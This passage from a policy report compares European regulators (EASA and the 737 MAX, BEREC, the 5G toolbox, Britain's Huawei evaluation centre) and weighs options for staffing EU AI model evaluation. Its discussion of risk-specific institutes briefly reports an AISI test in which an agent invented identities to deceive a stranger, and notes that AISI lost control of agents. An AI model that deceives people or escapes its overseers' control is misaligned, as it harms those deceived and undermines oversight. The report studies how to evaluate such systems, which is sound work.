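Audits take a lot of time, and EASA wants to do fewer of them on site. It has begun to grade states by maturity, send online surveys to the more mature ones, and combine several inspections into one visit. It tried three combined inspections in 2024. Surveys take fewer resources than on-site audits, but they mostly show what an authority believes about itself.

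### Sharing what goes wrong

EASA also coordinates ramp inspections, in which an inspector boards a visiting aircraft between flights to check its papers, equipment and visible condition. An inspector in Lisbon can check a Wizz Air jet no matter which authority supervises the airline, and the result goes into a shared database. EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026) records 10,683 inspections by 48 states at 346 airports. They covered 1,229 operators and produced 9,844 findings, 2,042 of them in the most serious category. EASA uses the data to tell states which airlines need more checks, so that they don't all inspect the same ones.

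The law on occurrence reporting gives authorities information that inspectors could not see. Pilots, mechanics and controllers have 72 hours to report anything that could endanger an aircraft, and their employer has another 72 hours to pass the report on. National authorities send the reports to a European repository. Employers may not punish people for mistakes they report, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. EASA also received 700 confidential reports in 2024, and its engineers took an average of 4.7 days to begin investigating a reported design fault.

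Accident investigators, who work separately from the regulators, make their own recommendations. AIN's *EASA* (2026) reports that EASA received 39 in 2025. Many were to strengthen aircraft systems and standards.

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, so they can find a fault before it kills anyone. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins only when harm has occurred.

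### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, and other countries had accepted its judgement.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is flight-control software. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's preliminary summary of its later review were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could repeat its command again and again. If that sensor failed,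 MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Within months, the FAA invited foreign regulators to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel had members from Europe, China, Brazil, Canada and elsewhere. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found several failures that made one another worse.

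The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. American law allows the agency to authorise company employees to approve designs on its behalf while they remain on the company's payroll. In Europe, by contrast, company engineers sign for their employer, and EASA makes its own decision about the parts it examines. The panel did not object to delegation as such, provided that the regulator stays closely involved. But AIN (2019) reports that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as in effect auditing its own design.

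The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the MAX's new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Delegation was meant to free the agency's experts for the hardest questions, but that depended on someone recognising that MCAS was one of them.

The panel found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, Reuters reported, so a reader had to piece it together from separate files. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing did not brief regulators adequately. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. The inspector general of the US Transportation Department later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the FAA staff who decided how much training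 pilots needed did not.

American accident investigators found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS command had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real emergencies, the pilots faced several warnings at once. A House of Representatives committee reported a year later that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of that result but did not pass it on.

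### What other countries did

Countries that import aircraft rarely repeat the whole certification. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, each side accepts most of the other's findings and reviews only selected points. EASA approved the MAX within weeks of the FAA and did not catch the danger in MCAS in its own checks. Most other authorities have far fewer engineers and relied even more on the American certificate.

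This reliance broke down after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA followed the next day, and the FAA acted only on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes without delegating any of the work, and would also review the wider flight-control design. EASA pilots flew the modified aircraft near Vancouver in September 2020. They and colleagues from the United States, Canada and Brazil also tested the new procedures in a simulator at Gatwick.

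The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. The repaired software compares two sensors, switches itself off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the nose rises too far. EASA's conditions differed slightly from the FAA's. For example, EASA lets pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning that could distract them, and at first it did not let them fly certain high-precision approaches. Boeing also agreed to work on another source of data about the aircraft's angle.

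EASA could make these demands because it had test pilots, flight-control engineers and the power to ban the aircraft from European airspace. It had all three in 2017 too, but was less willing then to assign scarce specialists to an aircraft that a trusted partner had already approved. A second evaluator adds little safety if it starts from the first one's conclusions, but repeating the entire evaluation is very expensive.

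In 2024, EASA closed its own project on the lessons of the 737 MAX. It published guidance on spotting unsafe conditions in reports of human error, since a system's behavior can lead a pilot into a mistake. It also proposed clearer reporting of incidents in which a design or procedure contributed to the error.

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and managers who interfere with those employees risk penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical systems until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised money for more specialists.

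The law kept delegation, which the FAA could hardly end without hiring much of Boeing's certification staff. It also required an expert panel to study how delegation worked in practice. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's engineers. Managers could still retaliate through the engineers' pay and furlough ranking.

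## Telecommunications: national regulators and a small European office

Europe's governments accepted central certification for aircraft designs, but they have twice refused to create a comparable agency for telecoms. National regulators keep most of the expertise and make most of the decisions. They meet in the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), which has a support office of 49 people in Riga. BEREC's members include the Portuguese regulator that would investigate the recruitment agent in the Lisbon case and the German regulator due to supervise AI.

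Much of a telecoms regulator's work is deciding whether a dominant company must open its network to rivals, and at what price. Both decisions depend on who owns the country's cables and how much competition already exists. Broadband markets differ between member states, whereas an aircraft design is the same in all of them, so the case for national expertise is stronger in telecoms than in aviation.

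### The authority that governments rejected

From 2002 the regulators cooperated through the European Regulators Group, which advised the Commission and agreed non-binding common positions. Phone companies operating in several countries complained that regulators interpreted the same EU law differently. In November 2007 the Commission proposed replacing the group with a European Electronic Communications Market Authority, which would have had its own expert staff and absorbed ENISA. The Commission also asked for a veto over remedies, the obligations that a regulator imposes on a dominant company.

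The European Parliament and the national governments rejected the proposed authority. Critics expected it to be an expensive bureaucracy far from the markets it would advise on. They also worried that its closeness to the Commission would weaken the regulators' independence.

The 2009 compromise left the national regulators in charge. It created BEREC, a board of their heads, and a separate office to support it. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* (2026), the Commission later proposed turning BEREC into a full agency. Parliament and the governments kept the two-part structure in the 2018 reform and gave BEREC more tasks, such as writing guidelines.

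### The office in Riga

The BEREC Office's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 17 temporary agents, 23 contract agents and nine experts on loan from national authorities. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur employs about 3,000 people, although many of them work on energy, post and railways. Portugal's ANACOM has about 400, and France's Arcep has fewer than 200.

The office organises meetings, pays travel costs, runs databases and drafts routine reports, such as those on roaming prices. About 19 full-time posts supported BEREC's working groups in 2025. According to the Commission's evaluation, more than 40% of the office's workload went on running the office itself, including recruitment, procurement and IT. Very small agencies have this problem because they need an accountant and a security officer whatever their size.

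### A market decision from start to finish

In 2024 the Estonian regulator sent Brussels its draft decisions on two broadband markets. In the first, companies rent the network owner's line for the last stretch to a customer's home. In the second, they buy access at a more central point in the network.

The national regulator first collects prices, costs and customer numbers from the companies and defines the market. It then decides whether any company has significant market power, meaning that it can largely ignore its competitors and customers. If one does, the regulator chooses remedies, such as a duty to rent out lines at a regulated price.

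After a national public consultation, the regulator sends the draft to the Commission, BEREC and the other national regulators, who have a month to comment. If the Commission has "serious doubts" about the market definition or the finding of market power, it sends a letter that blocks the draft for two more months. The Commission sent such letters to Estonia and Sweden at the end of 2024.

BEREC then sets up a temporary group of experts from the national regulators to draft an opinion on whether the Commission is right. The Swedish case concerned the fees that phone companies charge one another for connecting calls. The Commission sent its letter on 18 December 2024. The experts met online fifteen times, and BEREC adopted its opinion on 23 January 2025, 36 days after the letter.

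The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it makes the final decision. It can drop its doubts or order the regulator to withdraw the draft. It has less power over remedies. In most cases it can only recommend a change, and a regulator that disagrees may keep its remedy if it gives reasons.

The experts met three times and submitted their draft opinion to BEREC's board. The Estonian regulator withdrew its notification the same day, which ended the case early. The timing suggests that the prospect of an unfavourable opinion mattered, but the regulator may have had other reasons.

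The Commission rarely intervenes. BEREC issued 13 opinions on serious doubts between 2018 and 2024, four of them in 2018 and four in 2022. The office recorded 65 notifications in 2025, and if earlier years were similar, about 3% of notifications led to an opinion. This rate understates the Commission's influence because it leaves out cases like Estonia's, which ended before BEREC gave an opinion. Regulators may also write drafts that they expect the Commission to accept.

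There is less evidence that BEREC's opinions change the outcome. The Commission's evaluation describes them as timely and valuable, but the Commission can still overrule an opinion it values. The procedure's clearest benefit is that specialists from other countries examine a contested draft before it becomes binding, a review that the AI Act's objection procedure does not require.

### Who supplies the experts

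BEREC does its permanent work in twelve working groups on subjects such as roaming, network access and cybersecurity. National regulators supply each group's experts and its two co-chairs, whom BEREC elects for two years. The groups held 384 meetings in 2025, all but 22 of them online, and the office paid the travel costs of 199 experts.

The Commission's evaluation found that a national regulator gives BEREC the equivalent of four to six full-time staff on average. Across 27 countries, that adds up to roughly 110 to 160 full-time equivalents, at least twice the size of the Riga office. No country has to release a specialist permanently, and the experts still handle cases at home, which keeps their knowledge up to date.

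Some small countries contribute one full-time post, while some regulators contribute seven to ten in busy periods. BEREC often relies on the larger regulators to lead its working groups, and regulators told the evaluators that this could make some of its work less representative.

Small states still benefit, since their regulators can use guidelines they could not have written alone. The evaluation found BEREC especially useful to them as a common voice. Their regulators can also chair BEREC, as Slovenia's does in 2026, according to AKOS's *The Agency visits the BEREC Office in Riga* (2026). The role does not give a small regulator more economists or engineers, however.

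Pooling works less well when members are not responsible for the subject. BEREC keeps a database of ways to contact emergency services, but in some countries an authority other than the telecommunications regulator handles emergency calls. As a result, the information is inconsistent and the database is poor.

Another weakness is that BEREC tries to accommodate every national approach, even though it can usually decide by simple majority. Its guidelines on mapping broadband coverage, for example, give no clear instructions for measuring quality at peak times, so nobody can properly compare networks across countries. Uneven elicitation would make AI test results just as hard to compare.

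### The 5G toolbox

Assessing whether a foreign supplier's equipment is safe resembles model evaluation more than market analysis does. Much of the evidence is in the supplier's code, and intelligence services hold some of the rest.

In March 2019 the Commission asked every member state to assess the risks to its 5G mobile networks. National cybersecurity authorities, working with the Commission and ENISA, combined the results into a joint assessment that October. In January 2020 they published the EU's 5G security toolbox, which advised states to assess how risky each supplier was and to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. These parts include the core, which routes traffic and handles subscribers' data.

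The joint assessment gave states several things to consider about a supplier:

- whether a government outside the EU could put pressure on it;
- whether it could keep delivering equipment;
- how good its products and security practices were.

A laboratory can test only the quality of the products. The other judgements depend on intelligence, law and politics. The toolbox was not binding because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

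The states acted at very different speeds. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator made it a condition of its 5G auction that operators use no equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in the relevant networks. It relied on assessments by the armed forces and the security service. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024 and gave them until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks. By June 2023, 24 states had passed or were preparing laws that allowed them to restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions. The Commission stated that month that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but it could not force states to restrict them.

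The gap between Sweden and Germany is more likely due to cost than to a lack of technical skill, given the BSI's expertise. German operators had installed a great deal of Huawei equipment, while Sweden is home to Ericsson, one of Huawei's main competitors. States can agree on an assessment and still disagree about whether acting on it is worth the expense.

The Commission now wants binding rules. It proposed a second Cybersecurity Act the day before it proposed the Digital Networks Act, according to Global Law Experts. The cybersecurity proposal would let the EU require mobile operators to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers.

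### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Britain examined the code itself. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and the staff looked for weaknesses in products the company sold to British phone operators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say on which products they examined.

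An oversight board reported to the government every year. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how the centre could work independently of Huawei, which paid for it. The centre's managing director held a letter of authority from Huawei to control the budget, hiring and purchases. All permanent staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year.

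The centre evaluated both single products and whole networks as a particular operator had set them up. The AI Act, by contrast, splits oversight of components and the systems built around them between the AI Office and national authorities. The centre also checked whether Huawei had repaired earlier faults. The figures below come from the 2021 report and from the board's *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020*, each of which covers the previous calendar year.

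| Year of work | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Board's view of Huawei's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | No material progress |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | Limited progress |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | Individual faults repaired, but no overall improvement in software quality |

The drop in 2020 was largely due to the pandemic, because staff could do the sensitive work only inside the secure building.

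The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the arrangement was dealing with the risks. The *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance", and the next two reports reached the same conclusion. The centre found individual vulnerabilities, but the board worried more about how Huawei developed software, because poor methods would keep producing them.

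One long-running problem was that a very large number of Huawei's circuit boards used another company's old operating system, which was about to lose normal support. In 2018 the oversight board and the operators demanded a way to upgrade. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the circuit boards. In 2020 they fixed another 35%, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to be fixed.

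In 2019 the centre found critical weaknesses in equipment for fixed-line networks and traced them to particularly poor code. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* reports that one vulnerability from that year was "of national significance", but that Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it. The number of vulnerabilities had also risen significantly, which could mean that the code was worse or the testers were better. According to Li and Soo, the 2019 report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects.

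Reading the source code helps only if that code matches what runs in the network. The NCSC therefore wanted Huawei to show "binary equivalence", a match between the code in Banbury and the software in the products operators had installed. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met this standard for eight product versions. It promised to do the same for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from that December. An AI evaluator also has to check that the model in use is the one it tested, because a developer can change a model after the test.

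### What the centre could not do

The centre employed 39 people to examine a single supplier, about as many as the AI Office's entire safety unit. Six people resigned in 2019, and staffing fell as low as 34. Recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for clearance, and in 2018 one failed the check and had to leave. The board acknowledged that few people had the skills and could pass the vetting.

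Dependence on Huawei caused smaller difficulties. In 2020 the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late, although the board found that this had not harmed the centre's work. A contractual matter also restricted the NCSC's choice of products that year, and the board objected that nothing should limit that choice. The annual audit covered the centre's independence but not the quality of its testing. The NCSC reviewed the testing and called the centre's expertise "world-class", but it also directed the work.

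The centre had no power to make Huawei change its engineering. It sent its reports to the government, the operators and Huawei, and it raised the same concerns year after year. Its findings still gave the government and the operators detailed knowledge of the risk, which they could not have got from Huawei's own assurances.

American sanctions then made the work much harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which reduced the centre's productivity. Huawei moved the centre into a new, unlisted company in November 2020. By then the United States had tightened its rules on chips, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer vouch for some new products. The British government had already announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

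*Huawei legal notices issued* describes the later legal direction, which confirmed the end of 2027 as the deadline, banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and capped the company's share of the full-fibre access network at 35%. Skilled testers with access to the source code had not protected the arrangement from a foreign government's decision, much as ENISA's offer of access to Mythos 5 did not protect the agency from the American export order in June 2026.

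### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act. It would replace several telecoms laws, including the one that governs BEREC, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* (2026). BEREC would remain a board of national regulators, but the Riga office would become the Office for Digital Networks and do more of the technical work.

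| | Now | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership of working groups | Experts from national regulators | The office's staff could also chair them |
| Commission's power over remedies | Mostly recommendations | A veto over several remedies |
| Office's management board | Regulators and one Commission representative | The Commission would gain a veto on financial and staff matters |
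| Participants in working groups | National regulators | Other national authorities with relevant duties could take part |

BEREC would also get new tasks, including a Union preparedness plan for digital infrastructure, which Wired-Gov's *EU Commission Announces Digital Networks Act Proposal* (2026) describes as part of the effort to keep networks running in a major crisis. Agence Europe's *Digital Networks Act*, based on an early draft, reports that the Commission wanted a much greater governance role for BEREC.

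The Commission justifies strengthening the office in its evaluation, published the same day. It argues that the office should build its own expertise, take a central part in collecting and analysing data, and rely less on administrative work. More interesting jobs might also help the office keep staff, whose turnover was above 16% in 2022. The Commission accepts that these changes would probably require more people.

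The regulators see a transfer of power. In its March assessment, BEREC (2026) calls the working groups "the heart of the BEREC system" and warns that letting the office's staff lead them could make BEREC less grounded in national expertise. It objects that the Commission's criteria for vetoing remedies are unclear, and that a Commission veto over money and staff would upset the balance on the management board. It also fears that its independence would suffer if authorities that are not independent of their governments could join the working groups.

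The broadband maps and the emergency database support the Commission's complaint that national contributions don't form a consistent whole. But an office of 49 people cannot do the work of more than a hundred national staff, and its employees are not market analysts. Office staff could chair a group well if national experts still did the analysis, though the chair would have more influence over which questions the group asked.

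BEREC raises a related objection to the proposed "single passport", which would let a company operate across the EU after notifying one regulator. It expects companies to choose the most convenient regulator, which would have to enforce the rules for customers in other countries. BEREC supports other parts of the proposal, including a longer list of tasks that all national regulators have in common, which would reduce the mismatches that spoiled the emergency database.

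National governments had signalled before the proposal that they would resist central control, at least over radio spectrum. In December 2024 their ministers adopted conclusions defending the member states' role in managing it. The proposal would treat spectrum as a common European resource and give the Commission a veto in that field as well.

The act is still in negotiation. In October 2026 Michał Kobosko, the European Parliament's lead member on the file, presented a draft report to the industry committee. heise online's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) says the draft adds new points of dispute to the talks. *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn* (Stecher, 2026), published on a technology industry group's site, attacks it for extending telecoms obligations to new companies and for network fee provisions that would make large online services pay towards the cost of carrying their traffic.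 The 2018 rules continue to apply until Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

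## Proposals for sharing evaluation expertise in AI enforcement

The main proposals for sharing AI evaluators resemble existing arrangements for regulating medicines, aircraft, banks or radio equipment. AI differs from most of those fields in several ways. A handful of companies, mostly foreign, develop the most advanced models, and they can change a model within weeks. Evaluators have not agreed on standard tests, some of the best information about threats is secret, and few people are able to evaluate the models.

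Money is a smaller problem. EASA's 2026 budget, excluding its balancing item, is about €267,000 per staff member. At about €250,000 each, 200 evaluators would cost about €50 million a year, less than 1% of the largest fine the Commission could impose on Alphabet. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because AI teams need computing power and higher salaries.

### A larger AI Office

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called for more than 200 staff in the AI Office's safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. He counted about 85 people in the whole Office, only around 30 of them working on the Act, while Britain's institute had more than 150 staff though it had no law to enforce. The figure of 200 matched what Virkkunen had promised for the team that enforces the EU's platform rules, so it was a political benchmark more than an estimate of the Office's testing workload.

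The deadline passed with the Office far short of the target. In June 2026 it had just over 140 staff, including little more than 40 in the safety unit. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended a later target of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit is the starting point, it would have to grow by about 30 people a year. The whole Office grew by about 37 a year between Voss's count and Virkkunen's, so at that rate most recruits would have to go into model supervision.

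The strongest objection is that the Office couldn't fill the posts. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small. Many of the best move to the United States for higher pay, or choose cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels.

*The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (Petropoulos and Reddel, 2024) argues that good leaders attract good recruits. It notes that within three months of its founding, Britain's institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies, while the Commission had not yet appointed a head for its safety unit. Leadership probably helped the British institute, but it could also pay more and hire foreigners. A bigger budget in Brussels would achieve little unless lawmakers also loosened the citizenship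 rule and the pay scales.

A larger Office would resemble EASA, which employs the engineers who certify aircraft designs. The main reason for having EASA also applies to AI models, since a model, like an aircraft design, is the same in every member state. With so few developers, a single team could also get to know each of them. But EASA spent five years certifying the A321XLR under rules it had mostly fixed at the start. The AI Office would have to write its tests while the models were changing, and it would still depend on national services for secret information about weapons.

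### An independent agency

Petropoulos and Reddel also questioned whether one organisation should promote AI, keep it safe and regulate it, since those aims often conflict. Novelli and colleagues suggested turning the AI Office into an agency like EMA or the European Food Safety Authority. It would then have its own legal identity, more distance from the Commission's political priorities, and the power to make binding decisions that companies could appeal.

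They worried that such an agency might drift away from EU policy, become isolated, or limit its workload by accepting only "pure AI" cases and refusing products in which AI is one component. They responded that EU agencies usually stay close to the Commission department they work with, and that the Commission can keep its own unit that duplicates some of the agency's expertise. Duplication is an awkward remedy because both bodies would compete for the same few specialists.

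*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would enforce the AI Act, the platform laws and some data law with 450 to 500 staff, costing roughly €120 million a year at €250,000 each. Fees from the supervised companies would cover part of the cost.

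The strongest argument for a separate agency is that it would have no trade deal to protect. The Commission enforces law against American companies while it negotiates with the US government over trade and security, and in 2025 it delayed competition decisions against Apple and Meta after American tariff threats. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in an American model would benefit from working outside those negotiations.

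The staffing figures are less convincing. Zenner and Koomen assign 140 people to general-purpose models and data processing because they expect 10 to 14 companies in that field and want ten staff for each. They take this ratio from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which dates only from 2024 and so has little experience to pass on. The ratio suits supervising companies better than testing models, since an evaluator's workload depends on how many models a company releases and how many risks each one poses. The authority's plan for joint teams does look useful for AI. Agency staff and officials on loan from national authorities would supervise each company together, which would give people from Lisbon or Athens regular practice.

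Legal doctrine is a harder obstacle. In its 1958 *Meroni* ruling, the Court of Justice held that EU bodies outside the institutions may exercise only clearly defined executive powers. Zenner and Koomen reply that a 2014 judgment allowed agencies some discretion within precise limits, provided that objective conditions trigger their powers and courts can review their decisions. That test is difficult to meet for frontier models. Without settled standards, two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability, so deciding whether the conditions are met would require judgement. Zenner and Koomen would leave the Commission to decide which models carry systemic risk. This removes some of the difficulty, but they admit that some constitutional tension would remain.

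The agency would also start late and add few new testers. The proposal would create it with the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Act already requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and by August 2029 to assess whether the Union needs a dedicated agency. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's own enforcement teams, a figure that includes planned posts, many of them still empty.

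Zenner and Koomen propose a forum where EU regulators would share information and methods, and Novelli and colleagues propose a similar hub for AI. Both would cost little but would not do any testing.

### National institutes that each take one risk

If specialists prefer Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels, the EU could let them work there. A few national institutes would each specialise in one risk and test the important models for the whole Union. For example, Germany's BSI might cover cyber offence and a Dutch institute biological weapons. Five teams of 15 would cost about €19 million a year.

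Novelli and colleagues propose competence centres inside national regulators and a unit in the AI Office that would work with them and collect good and bad practice. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique supports pools of experts in *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025), presenting them as a way to make Europe more competitive in digital technology.

This is close to EMA's system of rapporteurs. A national institute can get secret threat information that its country's intelligence services may not want to send to the Commission, an advantage that a team in Brussels would struggle to match. But EMA's rapporteurs come from agencies that assess medicines every day, whereas the AI institutes would have little practice beyond their EU assignments. Developers of general-purpose models also do not pay application fees like those that fund EMA's rapporteurs, so the money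 would have to come from taxpayers or a new levy.

The main objection to dividing risks among institutes is that the risks overlap. AISI's incident in July 2026 began as a cyber test and ended with an agent inventing identities to deceive a stranger. An institute that checked only whether the agent got into the network might have missed the deception, which was more worrying. A second institute could review each test, as EMA's co-rapporteur does, but a full second assessment would require twice as many testers.

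Five institutes would also each have to negotiate access to models. ENISA waited more than three months between Anthropic's offer and its first use of Mythos 5. It would be simpler for the AI Office to obtain access once under Article 92 and appoint the institutes' staff as its experts.

### Shared laboratories

Article 84 already requires the Commission to designate at least one testing structure for national authorities, so a shared laboratory needs money and staff but no new law. Zenner and Koomen want their proposed agency to take over the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a JRC team that already provides technical support for enforcing the platform rules. The JRC also runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers. A common laboratory would save 27 authorities from buying servers and building cyber ranges that they would seldom use.

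A laboratory's tests depend on the skill of the people running them, and AISI lost control of agents despite having far more experience than most visiting officials would. The laboratory could instead keep permanent staff to run the tests, while the national official brought the case and explained what to look for. Thirty such staff would cost about €7.5 million a year, excluding computing.

Europe's official medicines laboratories test for one another in this way. AI testing laboratories could do the same with open-weight models, but a closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer may replace it before a second laboratory can repeat the test. A shared laboratory would therefore be most useful for open-weight models and for products like the Lisbon agent, whose makers are within reach of a national authority.

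### Accredited private evaluators

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked which tests governments should do themselves and which they can leave to private firms. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, ranging from aviation and nuclear cybersecurity to company accounts and radio devices. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and rated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how much it cost to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did more of the auditing where those ratings were high and where a few companies dominated the market.

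By one estimate, about 1,800 federal employees worked on the safety oversight of American aviation, but only eight worked on radio devices, which private laboratories test.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies, or outside specialists they appoint, carry out safety-critical tests, especially those that need more than ordinary customer access. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security and run standard benchmarks, subject to public checks. A jurisdiction as large as the EU might still need hundreds of public auditors. That estimate is rough because it rests partly on scaling other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, which can grow without companies releasing more models. The study also describes government practices but does not measure how well they work.

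Governments have since followed part of this advice. The AI Office now has a legal right to access models, the Commission has appointed outside specialists to run dangerous tests, such as those on CBRN weapons, and Illinois will require private audits from 2028. But no EU body has close to hundreds of people who can audit a frontier model.

The AI Office has also begun to consider who should count as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of the outside evaluators that developers hire under the code of practice. Applicants needed either experience of demanding tests, such as red-teaming, uplift studies and work on a model's internals, or a strong record of writing on AI governance. The workshop did not cover the Scientific Panel or the experts whom the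 Commission appoints under Article 92.

Because the code is voluntary, any requirements attached to it would bind only the developers that sign it, and Christoph notes that Meta had not. Developers also took part in drafting the code. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* summarises an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. Google, however, had complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

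Developers pay for most private evaluation, which keeps public costs low but gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Novelli and colleagues raise the same concern about notified bodies, which certify products under EU law, depend on fees from the companies they assess, and often outsource the work.

A regulator could choose the evaluator itself and charge the developer for the work. Novelli and colleagues point to Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets the criteria for judging health treatments and commissions independent reviews of the evidence. Zenner and Koomen would add a standing register of experts' commercial ties and a waiting period before an adviser could work on a case involving a former client. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, strict waiting periods might leave the regulator with nobody to appoint.

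American radio regulators can rely on private laboratories because a device either exceeds a published limit or doesn't. Some AI work, including security audits and standard benchmarks, is similarly clear-cut. But the results of tests for dangerous abilities depend on how hard the evaluator tried, which only another experienced evaluator can judge. Periodic audits also suit AI badly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or to intervene in time.

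### Foreign and international institutes

The cheapest option is to use the results of existing institutes. The EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. According to Christoph, the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. A liaison team of ten would cost the EU about €2.5 million a year.

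EASA similarly relied on the American FAA when it accepted most of the FAA's findings on the 737 MAX. This let a fatal fault through, even though both regulators were experienced and had a formal agreement. Relying on foreign results would be riskier in AI because the American centre has stopped publishing its research, Britain's AISI lost access to a new Anthropic model for at least 17 days after the White House intervened, and neither country has to share its classified findings with Brussels.

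Foreign results would still be useful as a second opinion. If AISI reported a dangerous ability that the AI Office had missed, the Office would know what to test for and could demand access to the model to check the result, but it would need its own testers to do that.

### How many specialists the EU would need

Suppose that testing a model for one kind of risk takes at least 15 specialists. This assumption is modest because Stein and colleagues expected up to a dozen people to gather the evidence on a single threat, and others have to manage the work and judge the results.

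If each of the 27 member states had one such group and five support staff, the Union would need 27 × 20 = 540 people. A central team with one group for each of the five risks in the AI Office's tender, plus 15 support staff, would need 90. Adding five national teams of 15, each specialising in one risk and using the central team's equipment, would bring that to 165. The totals change as follows if a useful group is smaller or larger:

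| Smallest useful group | 27 national teams | One central team | Central team and five national teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 270 | 40 | 65 |
| 10 | 405 | 65 | 115 |
| 15 | 540 | 90 | 165 |
| 30 | 945 | 165 | 315 |

For groups of *m* people, the national arrangement needs 27(*m* + 5) people in total, the mixed one 10*m* + 15 and the central one 5*m* + 15. Each extra person per group therefore adds 27, ten and five people respectively. The national arrangement needs the most people at every group size, and it achieves less with them because each country has only one group, which can test for one risk at a time. If a useful group has 30 people, the central team alone needs 165, close to Pour Demain's target.

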